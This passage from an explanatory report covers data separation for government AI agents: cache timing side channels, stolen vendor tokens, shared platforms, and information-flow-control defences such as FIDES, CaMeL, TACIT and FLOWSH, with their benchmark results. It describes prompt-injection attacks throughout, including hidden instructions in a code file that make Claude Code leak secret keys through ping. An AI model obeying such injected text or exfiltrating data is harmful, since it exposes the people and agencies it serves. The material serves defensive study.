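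At least five of the companies made changes after Gu and colleagues told them about the problem. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no sharing between separate accounts that used each service directly. But isolation failed when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that gives customers access to many companies' models and by default sends all their requests under its own account.

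Through the gateway, the timing difference at Fireworks was far too large to be chance. Groq's service reports how many words came from the cache, so Fahey did not need timing there, and every count it returned showed a match with the other account's prompt. OpenAI's service reported a match in only 4.8% of attempts, which is below Fahey's threshold for detection, although random prompts should never match. When customers supplied their own account keys, Fahey detected no sharing at any of the three.

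A government platform that forwards every office's requests under one departmental account would have the same weakness. The model company would keep the department's cache separate from other customers' caches, but the health and logistics offices would share it. Gu and colleagues suggest registering groups with different access as separate organisations. Another fix is an option in vLLM, a popular program for running models, that attaches a value to each request and lets only requests with the same value share cached work (*Governing the KV Cache*, 2026).

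Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to lose little of the benefit of caching, because different users seldom send prompts with the same long opening. Agents are more likely to do so, since they may all start from the same standing instructions. But an agency that separates three functions would still process those instructions only three times instead of once.

Newer defences try to recover the savings. *CachePrune* (2026) continues to share text that looks harmless and protects only the parts it identifies as sensitive, so it wouldn't help with a pill order that reveals something only when seen with a kit order. *Isonomy* (2026) isolates every request and reports nearly the throughput of full sharing, which would remove most of the reason to share. Attacks are improving too. *Mirage* (2026) describes PromptPeek, an attack that recovers prompts by trying possible continuations, and designs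 its own defence against an attacker who times the whole answer as it arrives.

A processing time can confirm a diagnosis even though it contains no text, but contract drafters seem to have regarded timings as harmless. An early version of GSA's clause, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, excluded processing times and word counts from protected data if they contained no government data or usage context.

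### Stolen tokens and foreign engineers

Stolen credentials for one vendor's product have already exposed the data of otherwise unconnected customers. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for sales that customers link to their Salesforce records using a token, a stored key that lets a program into an account without a password. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers' accounts. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the breach had potentially affected more than 700 organisations. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that the attackers also targeted tokens for Drift's other connections, and that Google advised customers to treat all of them as compromised.

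The victims had separate accounts and data, but a company that supplied one small add-on held access tokens for hundreds of them. A valid token works for anyone who presents it. The attackers did not need to trick a model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. If one vendor stores tokens for both the clinic system and the supply depot, someone who stole them could get into both. Tokens that expire within minutes and cover only the records needed for one job would limit the damage.

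A vendor's support staff can also link the agencies it serves. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's computer systems. US citizens with security clearances, known as digital escorts, supervised the work but often lacked the technical skill to police it. The arrangement had lasted nearly a decade. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft had used a similar one in a cloud service for civilian agencies. The reports describe a risk of theft but don't identify any data that an engineer stole.

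Official checks failed to stop the practice. ProPublica notes that since 2011, cloud companies have had to explain how staff who work with federal data will be authorised and screened. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government, but the security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. Assessors who rely on a vendor's description can miss what it leaves out.

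Microsoft said in July that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. In September, the Pentagon banned vendors from using staff based there on its systems and required records of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to ProPublica. The ban covers only China, and it doesn't help an escort who can't follow what an engineer is typing. An official who approves support sessions for an AI platform could have the same difficulty. Encrypting data with keys that the agency holds depends less on people watching closely. But the model has to work on readable text, so an engineer who controls the running machine may still be able to see it.

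### Does a common platform mean common data?

Palantir, the US data analytics company that makes Maven, is a good test case because it supplies several agencies whose data many people want kept apart. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* published an internal company page about a system that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people to deport. The Intercept (2025) cites classified documents, published in 2017, that show how Palantir's software helped the National Security Agency and its allies conduct surveillance.

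In May 2025, the *New York Times* reported that Palantir would play a central role in a White House plan to increase data sharing between agencies, and raised the possibility of a master list of personal information on Americans. Israel Hayom (2025) describes a concern that Palantir's talks with the tax and social security agencies could lead to a central database.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, called the *Times* report ridiculous. The company said it "never collects data to unlawfully surveil Americans" and that Foundry, its data platform, has "granular security protections". It has also denied building a master database for ICE, a denial that the digital rights group EFF calls a red herring.

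EFF has a point, because agencies can combine records without a single database. If software can query tax, health and immigration systems whenever a user asks about a person, the user gets much the same result. Palantir's statement doesn't exclude this, since it rules out only unlawful surveillance. But Palantir is right that agencies can use the same platform without sharing data. Two agencies can run separate copies of the same program, just as two hospitals can use the same spreadsheet software without seeing each other's patient records.

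The public documents show that several agencies buy from Palantir and that it has built tools to combine data for at least one of them. They neither show nor rule out that information supplied by one agency has reached another through the company. In a March letter, Palantir (2026) says its contracts restrict how specific it can be, especially about customers in secure government settings. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know which agencies share an installation, what connections exist between installations, and who can change the permissions.

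The critics have a stronger case about what could happen next. If agencies use unrelated systems, joining their data takes a long project that many people would notice. On a common platform, an administrator may be able to do it by changing a few permissions. Someone would still have to order the merger, but the platform makes that order much easier to carry out.

### One vendor or several?

An agency might try to avoid these problems by using a different vendor for each function. Whether this helps depends on which harm the agency wants to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, and that breaches at different vendors are independent.

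| | One vendor for three functions | A vendor for each function |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one function is exposed | 2% | 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9% |
| Chance that the operation's plan is exposed | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that two or more functions are exposed together | 2% | About 0.12% |

Using separate vendors doesn't protect the plan, which has one vendor either way. It makes at least one breach almost three times as likely, but makes a combined breach about 17 times less likely. That is a strong argument for using different vendors where the danger comes from combining the records, as it does with the pill orders, kit orders and clinic appointments.

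The figures make the second arrangement look better than it is, for two reasons. An agency with one vendor can examine that vendor more closely, and if that cuts the risk to 1%, the plan is safer with the single vendor. Breaches are also not fully independent, because rival vendors may rent the same cloud or install the same add-on, as Drift's customers did.

The agents still have to exchange messages, and every connection between vendors needs its own credentials and checks. If every vendor connects to every other, *n* vendors have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, so three vendors have three connections and eight have 28. An agency that cannot secure 28 connections may be better off with fewer vendors.

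US policy favours using several AI vendors, but mainly for reasons other than keeping agencies' information separate. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* quotes an OMB warning about "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". Emil Michael's case for using several models at the Pentagon was about performance.

Buying more models does little for separation if they all run on one platform. The switch away from Anthropic that Vincent describes changed the model behind Maven, but the platform was still Palantir's. To get the benefit of separate vendors, an agency would have to separate the platforms too, or at least require its one platform company to use different encryption keys, log stores and administrators for each function. The second option costs less and would limit the damage from a stolen token or a careless engineer, but not from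 a breach of the systems that manage all the keys.

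## How can labels on data control what an agent sends?

Information-flow control (IFC) labels data, carries the labels to everything derived from it, and checks them before data leaves. It addresses the case where an agent opens a file for a good reason and then copies part of it into a message it has permission to send. Separate vendors, encryption keys and log stores don't help in that case, because they limit who can reach stored data.

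### What access control misses

If the health agent copies Corporal Hughes's diagnosis into a drug order, both permission checks pass, because the agent's job requires it to read the record and write to the logistics agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares access control to a gate, which either lets an agent use a resource or blocks it. Once the agent has access, nothing controls where the data goes next.

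A complete solution would guarantee noninterference, the strict standard mentioned earlier, which researchers at SRI, a Californian research institute, developed in the early 1980s. It requires that changing the secret inputs never changes what an outsider sees. If *p* is everything the outsider may know, and *s* and *s′* are any two versions of the secrets, then

view(*p*, *s*) = view(*p*, *s′*).

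Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* notes that Bell and LaPadula's rules are a mechanism for preventing illegal flows but don't define what "no illegal flow" means. Noninterference supplies a definition. Under it, if someone rewrote Hughes's medical record overnight and changed nothing else, the supply depot would have to receive exactly the same messages the next day.

Permission checks can't guarantee this, partly because information can flow without anyone copying it. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* gives the example of a program with the line "if a = 0 then b := 0". Suppose b starts at 1. If it is still 1 at the end, anyone who can see b knows that a is not 0, although the program never copied a. Denning called this an implicit flow and direct copying an explicit flow. An agent that writes to the depot only when a soldier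 can't take mefloquine creates an implicit flow, because the depot also learns something on days when no message arrives.

Noninterference is too strict for most real work, so working systems provide a weaker guarantee. Noninterference would forbid releasing even the total of 40 drug courses, because the total would fall to 39 if Hughes's history of depression were removed from the record.

### How labels combine

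Denning's labels form a lattice, a set with an order that determines where information may flow. Denning derived this structure from the need for consistency. If information may flow from label A to label B, and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C. Otherwise, two permitted copies could achieve a forbidden flow. Any two labels also have a join, which is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. Anything computed from two items gets the join of their labels.

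| Kind of label | First item | Second item | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level and compartments | (l₁, C₁) | (l₂, C₂) | (the higher of l₁ and l₂, C₁ ∪ C₂) |
| List of permitted readers | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ ∩ R₂ |
| Integrity | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |

Combining data adds compartments and shortens the reader list, and both changes reduce the number of people who may see the result. Suppose all three of the battalion's agents may read the drug manual, but only the health agent may read Hughes's record. A text based on both has the reader list {health, logistics, intelligence} ∩ {health} = {health}, so it can't go to the logistics agent.

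Because the join is the least restrictive label possible, anyone who may receive two items separately may also receive them combined. The orders for malaria pills and cold-weather kit both have the label (Controlled, {Supply}), and the join of their labels is the same, so these labels can't show that the two orders together indicate a destination. As with the Chinese Wall model, someone would have to identify the combination in advance and put the orders in separate compartments.

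### Running an agent with labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these joins to an agent. The platform computes all the labels outside the model, roughly as follows.

1. **Label each input.** Every document, message and tool result gets a confidentiality label, for who may receive it, and an integrity label, for whether an attacker could have written it.
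2. **Update the context.** The platform keeps one label for the whole context and joins it with the label of each new item.
3. **Label the model's output.** Whatever the model writes gets the context's label, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced it.
4. **Check the tool call.** The platform compares the labels on the call with the tool's policy and refuses the call if they don't satisfy it.
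5. **Label the result.** If the call runs, its result gets the join of the call's labels and the labels of any data the tool read. The agent then goes back to step 2.

Two policies provide most of the control. The first applies to actions with serious consequences and allows a call only if its label is trusted. The second, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls "permitted flow", allows a message only if every recipient has permission to read everything that went into it.

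Suppose the intelligence agent has to report to a planning officer and tell the health agent when the battalion must be fit. This example uses the same labels as the earlier one for Bell and LaPadula's rules, with integrity added.

| Step | What happens | Label of the new item | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the officer's request | (Controlled, no compartments), trusted | (Controlled, no compartments), trusted |
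| 2 | It reads a message from the logistics agent that quotes a supplier's delivery note | (Controlled, {Supply}), untrusted | (Controlled, {Supply}), untrusted |
| 3 | It reads the plan for the operation | (Secret, {Plan}), trusted | (Secret, {Plan, Supply}), untrusted |
| 4 | It writes one message to the health agent and one to the officer | (Secret, {Plan, Supply}), untrusted | No change |

The health agent may receive only (Controlled, {Health}). Secret is above Controlled, and {Health} contains neither Plan nor Supply, so the platform blocks the first message. The officer has a secret clearance and admission to Plan and Supply, so the second message goes through. If the agent also tried to change the delivery date in the supply system, the policy for serious actions would stop it, because the supplier's note made the context untrusted.

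Bell and LaPadula's rules would give the same result for both messages, but they fix a program's label in advance. Here the agent's label rises only as it reads. After step 2, the agent could still have asked the logistics agent a question about stock, which a program permanently labelled Secret could not do. The health agent would still need an exception to receive the date.

Some systems allow a message if it satisfies either policy, so data may go to someone outside its reader list as long as no untrusted text could have prompted the agent to send it. This is reasonable protection against prompt injection but does little about ordinary oversharing, which caused most of the message leaks in AgentLeak. If the health agent has read only trusted medical records and carelessly includes Hughes's diagnosis in an order, the system allows the message. An agency that wants to keep its functions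 separate needs to enforce permitted flow even when the agent has read no untrusted text.

### Handling text without reading it

Under the basic algorithm, once the agent reads a single untrusted note, the platform blocks every serious action for the rest of the session. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES that avoids this problem by letting an agent handle data without reading it.

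When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context has, FIDES stores it in a hidden variable. The model receives only a name, such as "note_1", so the context's label doesn't change. FIDES can hide single fields, so the model may see an email's date but not its text. To forward the note, the model calls the email tool with note_1 as the message and the depot manager as the recipient, and the platform inserts the text as the call runs. The decision to send has a trusted label even though the text doesn't, and a policy can set separate conditions for each. The text also keeps its confidentiality label, so the platform can still block an email that would send a medical record to the depot.

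Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. FIDES gives that job to a second, quarantined model that has no access to tools. The main model, called the planner, might have it summarise note_1, and the platform puts the summary in another hidden variable with the joined label. Instructions hidden in the note can still corrupt the summary, but they can't make the quarantined model send an email, and the planner never reads them. The developer Simon Willison proposed this division of work in 2023.

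Sometimes the planner's next step depends on something in the text. FIDES can then restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The type becomes part of the answer's label. Unlike free text, a yes or no carries only one bit of information, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner read it and still take serious actions.

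Restricted types also limit how much of a secret can leak, but a value of the permitted type can still reveal one. The health agent has to send the number of soldiers who need the alternative drug, which for a battalion of 600 is a whole number from 0 to 600. Such a number can carry log₂ 601 ≈ 9.2 bits, enough to identify one soldier. If the agent sent Hughes's position on the battalion list instead of the total, a type check alone would allow it.

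Costa and colleagues sort tasks by how much the planner has to learn from the data. The examples in this table use the supplier's delivery note.

| Class of task | Example | What the planner needs | Share of the 97 test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data independent | Forward the note to the depot manager | A hidden variable | About a quarter |
| Data independent, with a query | Summarise the note and send the summary | A hidden variable and the quarantined model | About half |
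| Data dependent | Rebook the transport if the note reports a delay | Some information from the note itself | About a fifth |

In the first two classes, the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the note contains, so the planner never needs to see it. In the third, the right action depends on the note's contents. A yes or no answer is enough for the transport example, but not for a request to follow whatever instructions a document contains.

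### How well FIDES worked

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and prompt injection attacks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open a hidden variable and follow the instructions inside. With the checks on, none succeeded, although AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes that the researchers examined and ruled out.

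Security reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. These are the results with OpenAI's o1 model and no attacks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84% | 44% | 61% |

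Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. That is a real improvement, but its completion rate was also 23 points lower than that of an agent with no checks, which matters to an agency deciding whether to adopt it. Much of this loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy is designed to prevent.

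The researchers marked every field that an AgentDojo attack uses as untrusted, so the zero result shows that the mechanism works when the labels are right. They didn't test the restricted output types, and they hid data based only on its integrity label. AgentDojo is also no longer a hard test. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model it evaluated resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies switched off, so a perfect score with a recent model is weak evidence that the defence around it works.

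FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It prevents an agent from copying secret data directly to places an outsider can see, but the outsider may still infer secrets from which tools the agent used. Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference would in effect ban an agent from writing to any public place once it had used a tool that might read secrets. Explicit secrecy would stop the health agent from sending Hughes's diagnosis to the depot, but the depot could still draw conclusions if the agent contacted a particular supplier only when a soldier had a history of depression.

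Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could use FIDES, which began as a research system, in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's documentation lists the confidentiality labels in FIDES as public, private and user identity, so an agency would probably have to add its own compartments.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

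CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also uses a quarantined model but separates planning from data more strictly. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program before any tool has returned anything. An interpreter then runs the program, calling the quarantined model whenever a step requires reading untrusted text. The privileged model never sees the results, so nothing in a delivery note can add a step to the plan. FIDES, by contrast, lets its planner choose each step as it goes and relies on labels to stop a bad choice.

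An agent following a fixed plan can still carry out the right steps with the wrong data. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. The plan is what the user wanted, but the money goes to the attacker. CaMeL guards against this by attaching metadata to every value that records where it came from and who may receive it, then checking the metadata against a policy written for each tool. A payment policy could require the account number to come from a trusted source. Such policies can be more precise than simply comparing labels, but someone has to write each one correctly.

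Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, extends the idea to memory. It stores results from one request with their labels attached and shows later planners only a description of each result. It checks each plan in full before any tool runs. If the health agent saved a note about Hughes and mefloquine, the note would still be labelled Health three weeks later, and a plan that sent it to the logistics agent would fail the check. On a version of AgentDojo with several linked requests, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time. However, turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many useful actions depend on outside data.

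### Keeping secrets from the cloud model

FIDES and CaMeL trust the model that does the planning. An agency might not want to trust it, especially if the model runs on a vendor's servers and the vendor keeps logs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that treats the cloud model as a possible attacker.

In TACIT, the agent writes short programs in Scala instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. When a program reads a protected file, it gets the text in a sealed container whose data type is called Classified. The program can transform the text inside the container, for example by counting the words, but only with a pure function, meaning one that can't write to a file, use the network or have any other effect outside itself. The result stays sealed. If the cloud model writes a program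 that tries to email the contents, the compiler rejects it.

The cloud model also can't read what is in the container. If a program prints a sealed value, the user sees the text on a separate channel, while the model receives the word "Classified" and a row of asterisks. If a task requires understanding the text, the program passes the container to a trusted local model, which returns its answer in another sealed container. The battalion's cloud model could write a program that finds a suitable drug for each soldier, has a local model read the 600 medical records, and delivers a list to the doctor. Nothing from the records would reach the vendor's logs through the cloud model's context.

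Odersky and colleagues gave two cloud models 131 trials each on a software project with a folder of secrets. Most trials combined an ordinary task with a prompt injection, and in 11 the user asked for the secrets directly or impersonated someone entitled to them. Neither model leaked anything with the Classified type. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, including 8 of the 11 trials with a malicious user. The protection didn't make the models less useful. Sonnet completed 99% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83% without, though the researchers think their time limits may explain part of the difference.

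The researchers also ran TACIT on AgentDojo and compared it with CaMeL's published results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of the 963 attacks succeeded against either system, and with o4-mini, one succeeded against each. The researchers describe the two systems' task completion as comparable, which overstates TACIT's results in some cases. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed more tasks in all four areas, including 81% of the office tasks against TACIT's 53%. With Gemini, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks against CaMeL's 1%, and the other areas were closer. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the choice of design.

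For a government, the bigger gap is that the tests had only one kind of secret. They distinguished classified text from everything else but did not distinguish Health from Plan, so a program could in principle combine the two inside one container. An agency would need a separate type or permission for each compartment. Odersky and colleagues leave a full test with several agents to later work.

### What the guarantee assumes

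Unlike a model's training or a filter, IFC can give a guarantee that holds however the model behaves, but only if the labels are correct, the checking is complete and the tools are trustworthy.

The platform calculates from the labels on the data, even if they are inaccurate. Costa and colleagues, for example, treated only an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. If a clerk saves a clinic letter in the supply folder and the platform labels it Supply, the letter will still reach the depot even though every later calculation is correct.

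Complete checking means that no data can leave without passing the label check. This is fairly easy for a tool that emails a named person. It is much harder for a shell, the command line on which many agents run programs, because one short command can start other programs that open thousands of files. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each shell command in a sealed environment, records every file the command opens, and sends all its network traffic through a checkpoint. The system holds back changes to files until the command has finished and passed the check. It also stores labels with the files themselves, so that they survive into later sessions. If the record of opened files has a gap, the system applies the strictest label, because the command may have read anything.

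FLOWSH's security test was also tougher than usual. Once an attacker's text reached the model, Kim and colleagues let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote, so the result didn't depend on how well the model resisted. None of the 40 attacks succeeded. But with GPT-6.2 Sol and nobody available to approve exceptions, the agent completed only 59% of office tasks, against 94% with no protection. It completed all 24 runs in which the inputs were entirely trusted or entirely public, but only 6 of the 27 that mixed untrusted text with confidential data. The battalion's logistics agent handles that mix all day, because it reads suppliers' notes alongside confidential orders.

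Completion rose to 88% when a simulated, error-free approver could allow blocked actions. The agent asked for approval about 1.2 times per completed task, compared with 6.7 for an agent that had to ask about every action it couldn't show to be safe. A real official would make some mistakes, but fewer requests should leave more time to consider each one. These figures come from a policy that let confidential data go anywhere if the context was trusted. Kim and colleagues say a stricter policy, which would also catch the model's own mistakes, may require more approvals.

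Even a complete set of checks covers only the channels its designers considered. FIDES and TACIT both exclude timing channels, so neither would stop the supply clerk in the earlier example from confirming Hughes's diagnosis through a shared cache.

The tools also have to do what their policies assume. If a messaging tool sends a note to the doctor and also keeps a copy on its maker's server, the platform will have checked the doctor's right to read the note but not the maker's. SPA allows for malicious tools when it protects the plan, but it relies on whoever deploys the agent to set the right policy for each tool. TACIT's guarantee depends on a trustworthy compiler, library and local model, and it becomes weaker when a program runs an outside command that the compiler can't inspect. An agency that adopts any of these systems therefore has less reason to worry about the model, but it has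 to examine the surrounding software much more carefully.

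## Where does information-flow control for agents fall short?

Under information-flow control (IFC), an agent's labels get stricter as it reads, and nothing in the basic algorithm loosens them. After enough reading, every output carries every label and the agent can send almost nothing, a problem security engineers call label explosion.

### How labels pile up

Suppose a staff officer who is admitted to all the battalion's compartments uses one agent for a morning's work. The table uses the same labels as the earlier examples.

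| Time | What the agent reads | Label of the context afterwards | Which of the battalion's agents it may write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The canteen rota | (Controlled, no compartments) | All three |
| 09:00 | A stock report | (Controlled, {Supply}) | Logistics and intelligence |
| 10:00 | The number of soldiers fit to travel | (Controlled, {Health, Supply}) | None |
| 11:00 | The plan for the operation | (Secret, {Health, Plan, Supply}) | None |

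At noon, the officer asks the agent to tell the depot that the canteen will close early. The platform blocks the message, although the message has nothing to do with the plan or anyone's health. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracing which inputs shaped an output as an open problem and says that, for now, a platform can only assume that all of them did.

A new session would fix the canteen message but wouldn't help with a task that needs data from several compartments, such as telling the depot how many doses to deliver by the date in the plan. Labelling smaller pieces of the context doesn't help either, because the output still inherits the label of every piece the model reads.

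*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with labels that measure how much information an output carries about each source. The canteen message would carry close to zero bits about the plan, so a platform could release it.

But the number of bits is a poor guide to harm. If the army could plausibly go to 50 places, identifying the destination takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. Identifying a delivery date within the next year takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits, so a limit high enough to let the depot have the date would also let the destination through. Small leaks add up, since six messages of one bit each can distinguish 2⁶ = 64 places. An agency would need different limits for different secrets, and would have to count everything a recipient had already received.

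It would also need a way to measure the flow. The paper suggests removing or changing an input and observing how the agent's actions change. If the agent writes the same canteen message without the plan in its context, the plan probably didn't affect it. This test can miss a leak when two sources contain the same fact. If the deployment date is in both the plan and a supply order, removing only one of them may not change the message. The paper also suggests tracing information through the model's internal calculations. It presents both methods as research directions and doesn't test them.

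### Getting more work past the checks

Some blocked actions could be avoided if the model that plans the work were given the rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives its planner the policy for each tool and the current label of its context. Before opening hidden text, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the tools it plans to use afterwards.

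Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of text, which means treating it as trusted. Suppose a supplier's email lists ten changes to an order. An agent that reads the email without an endorsement would need approval for each change, but Prudentia can ask the person once to endorse the email. That saves nine interruptions, but it makes a mistake in that one decision more serious, because the endorsement covers any hidden instructions the person misses.

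The researchers let every agent in the comparison ask for approval. These are their results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals used across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same agent with IFC | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

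IFC looks less limiting in the first row than in the earlier FIDES results, which compared a protected agent with one that could do anything without asking. Many real agents have to ask a person before they act, and they get little done when nobody answers. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The approval counts assume that a person would approve every blocked action in a successful run, so they don't measure how often real people would approve an attack.

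Prudentia did even better on WASP, a test with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. However, the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading the untrusted text. The battalion's logistics agent, by contrast, has to read suppliers' notes to do its job.

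Strict checks can stop much of an agent's work. Girrens and Wang's SPA checks each plan before it runs and keeps labels on stored results. If a plan fails, the planner can't try again, because repeated attempts could become a search for a plan that gets past the checks. In tests with several linked requests, the label check ended about 45% of runs.

SPA is also stricter than FIDES about indirect leaks. If a plan orders another drug only when a soldier's record mentions depression, the order inherits the record's Health label, even if its text contains only the drug's name. This keeps the depot from inferring something about the record from whether an order arrives, but it also blocks the order the doctor wanted to send.

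The labels only slightly reduced SPA's use of its memory. When an earlier result was available, later plans retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the checks on and 95.4% with them off.

The label checks reduced successful attacks only from 0.3% of runs to 0.2%, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all of them. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack hardly tests malicious text that lies dormant in memory. It also doesn't test ordinary oversharing, where a fixed plan offers no protection if the plan itself sends Corporal Hughes's diagnosis to the depot. The results therefore measure the drawbacks of labels much better than their benefits.

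Command lines are another source of excess labels. FLOWSH, the shell described earlier, records which files a command opens, but not how the command uses them. It assumes the command reads each file in full, and it gives everything the command writes one combined label. If a command saves a stock total and only then opens the plan, the total still gets the plan's label. Labels for websites are also too coarse, because FLOWSH gives every page on GitHub the same label, whoever wrote it.

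How much information-flow control reduces task completion depends heavily on the kind of work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 general command-line tasks, Kim and colleagues found that completion fell from 77.9% to 61.8% when nobody could approve exceptions, a much smaller loss than on office tasks. The files in the Terminal-Bench tasks started out trusted and public, so label conflicts were less likely. With an approver available, FLOWSH completed 67.8% of the tasks and made 0.4 approval requests per completed task, compared with 77.5% and 9.7 requests for an unrestricted shell that asked about every action it couldn't prove safe.

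According to Anthropic figures cited by Kim and colleagues, users approve about 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and pay less attention as requests accumulate. In 39 of 45 simulated attacks, FLOWSH's first request was about the attack itself, so harmless requests would not have tired the user beforehand. Nobody has yet tested whether real people would recognise those attacks.

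### Who assigns the labels?

An agency with millions of files and thousands of tools can't label them all by hand, so it will be tempted to have a model do it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that tries this for tools. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, which means it enforces central rules that the agent can't change. Each tool gets five labels, including how sensitive its actions are, whether its results contain personal data, and whether those results could contain malicious text. One rule stops unverified outside text from leading to an action of moderate or high sensitivity.

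OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators labelled 80 tools independently. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of labels on which the two agreed and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The overall score was 0.95, which sounds reassuring, but it was only 0.87 for personal data and 0.77 for sensitivity. For example, the model gave a tool that opens web pages low sensitivity, while the annotators chose moderate because it could lead to a phishing site. The lower label would exempt the tool from the rule above.

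SEAgent blocked every attack in two large sets of tests, but people had first checked and corrected the model's labels. The result is therefore evidence that the enforcement works, but not that the model can label reliably without human review. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule forbids, so a label that is too low can let an attack through without warning.

A label that is too strict stops legitimate work. In two test tasks, an agent looked something up on Wikipedia, which SEAgent had labelled as unverified, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. SEAgent blocked both actions. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent such false alarms. It would, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then plant instructions there that SEAgent would treat as trusted.

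If the AI in the Pentagon's classification pilot labels documents itself, instead of suggesting labels to an official, every later check will rely on any labels it gets wrong.

Suppose the AI marks the battalion's plan as Controlled with no compartments. All three agents are then allowed to read it, every check passes, and nobody receives an alert. If a copy leaves the network, nobody can retrieve it. Suppose instead that the AI marks an order for cold-weather kit as Secret. The order never reaches the depot, and the soldiers may arrive without warm clothing. People could also die from this mistake, but someone is likely to notice that the kit hasn't come.

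Labels that are too strict also make label explosion worse. If 1% of files are labeled too strictly and an agent reads 50 files in a session, it has about a 39% chance of reading at least one mislabeled file (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). One such file can restrict everything the agent writes for the rest of the session.

People complain about missing orders but seldom notice leaks, so an agency that corrected its labelling model mainly in response to complaints would gradually push labels down. Regular checks on a random sample of files with low labels would help correct this. The agency also has to choose how the model handles uncertain cases. Under the White House's 2009 order on classification, officials in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, whereas FLOWSH applies the strictest label when its records have a gap. Copying either rule into an AI classifier is a policy decision,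 because the first guards against needless secrecy and the second against leaks.

### When software ignores its own rules

Correct labels don't help if software fails to check them. In February 2026, Microsoft confirmed that a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot had let its chat assistant summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where customers had set a policy to prevent this. The assistant was working on users' own mail, so the fault didn't show one person's secrets to another, but it did put text into the model's context that the policy was meant to keep out. NHS England is giving Copilot to hundreds of thousands of staff, so a similar fault there could affect a lot of clinical correspondence.

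*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a comparable gap in Claude Code. The product asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it allowed ping, which tests the connection to another computer, without approval. Hidden instructions in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in the address that ping looked up, sending them to the attacker.

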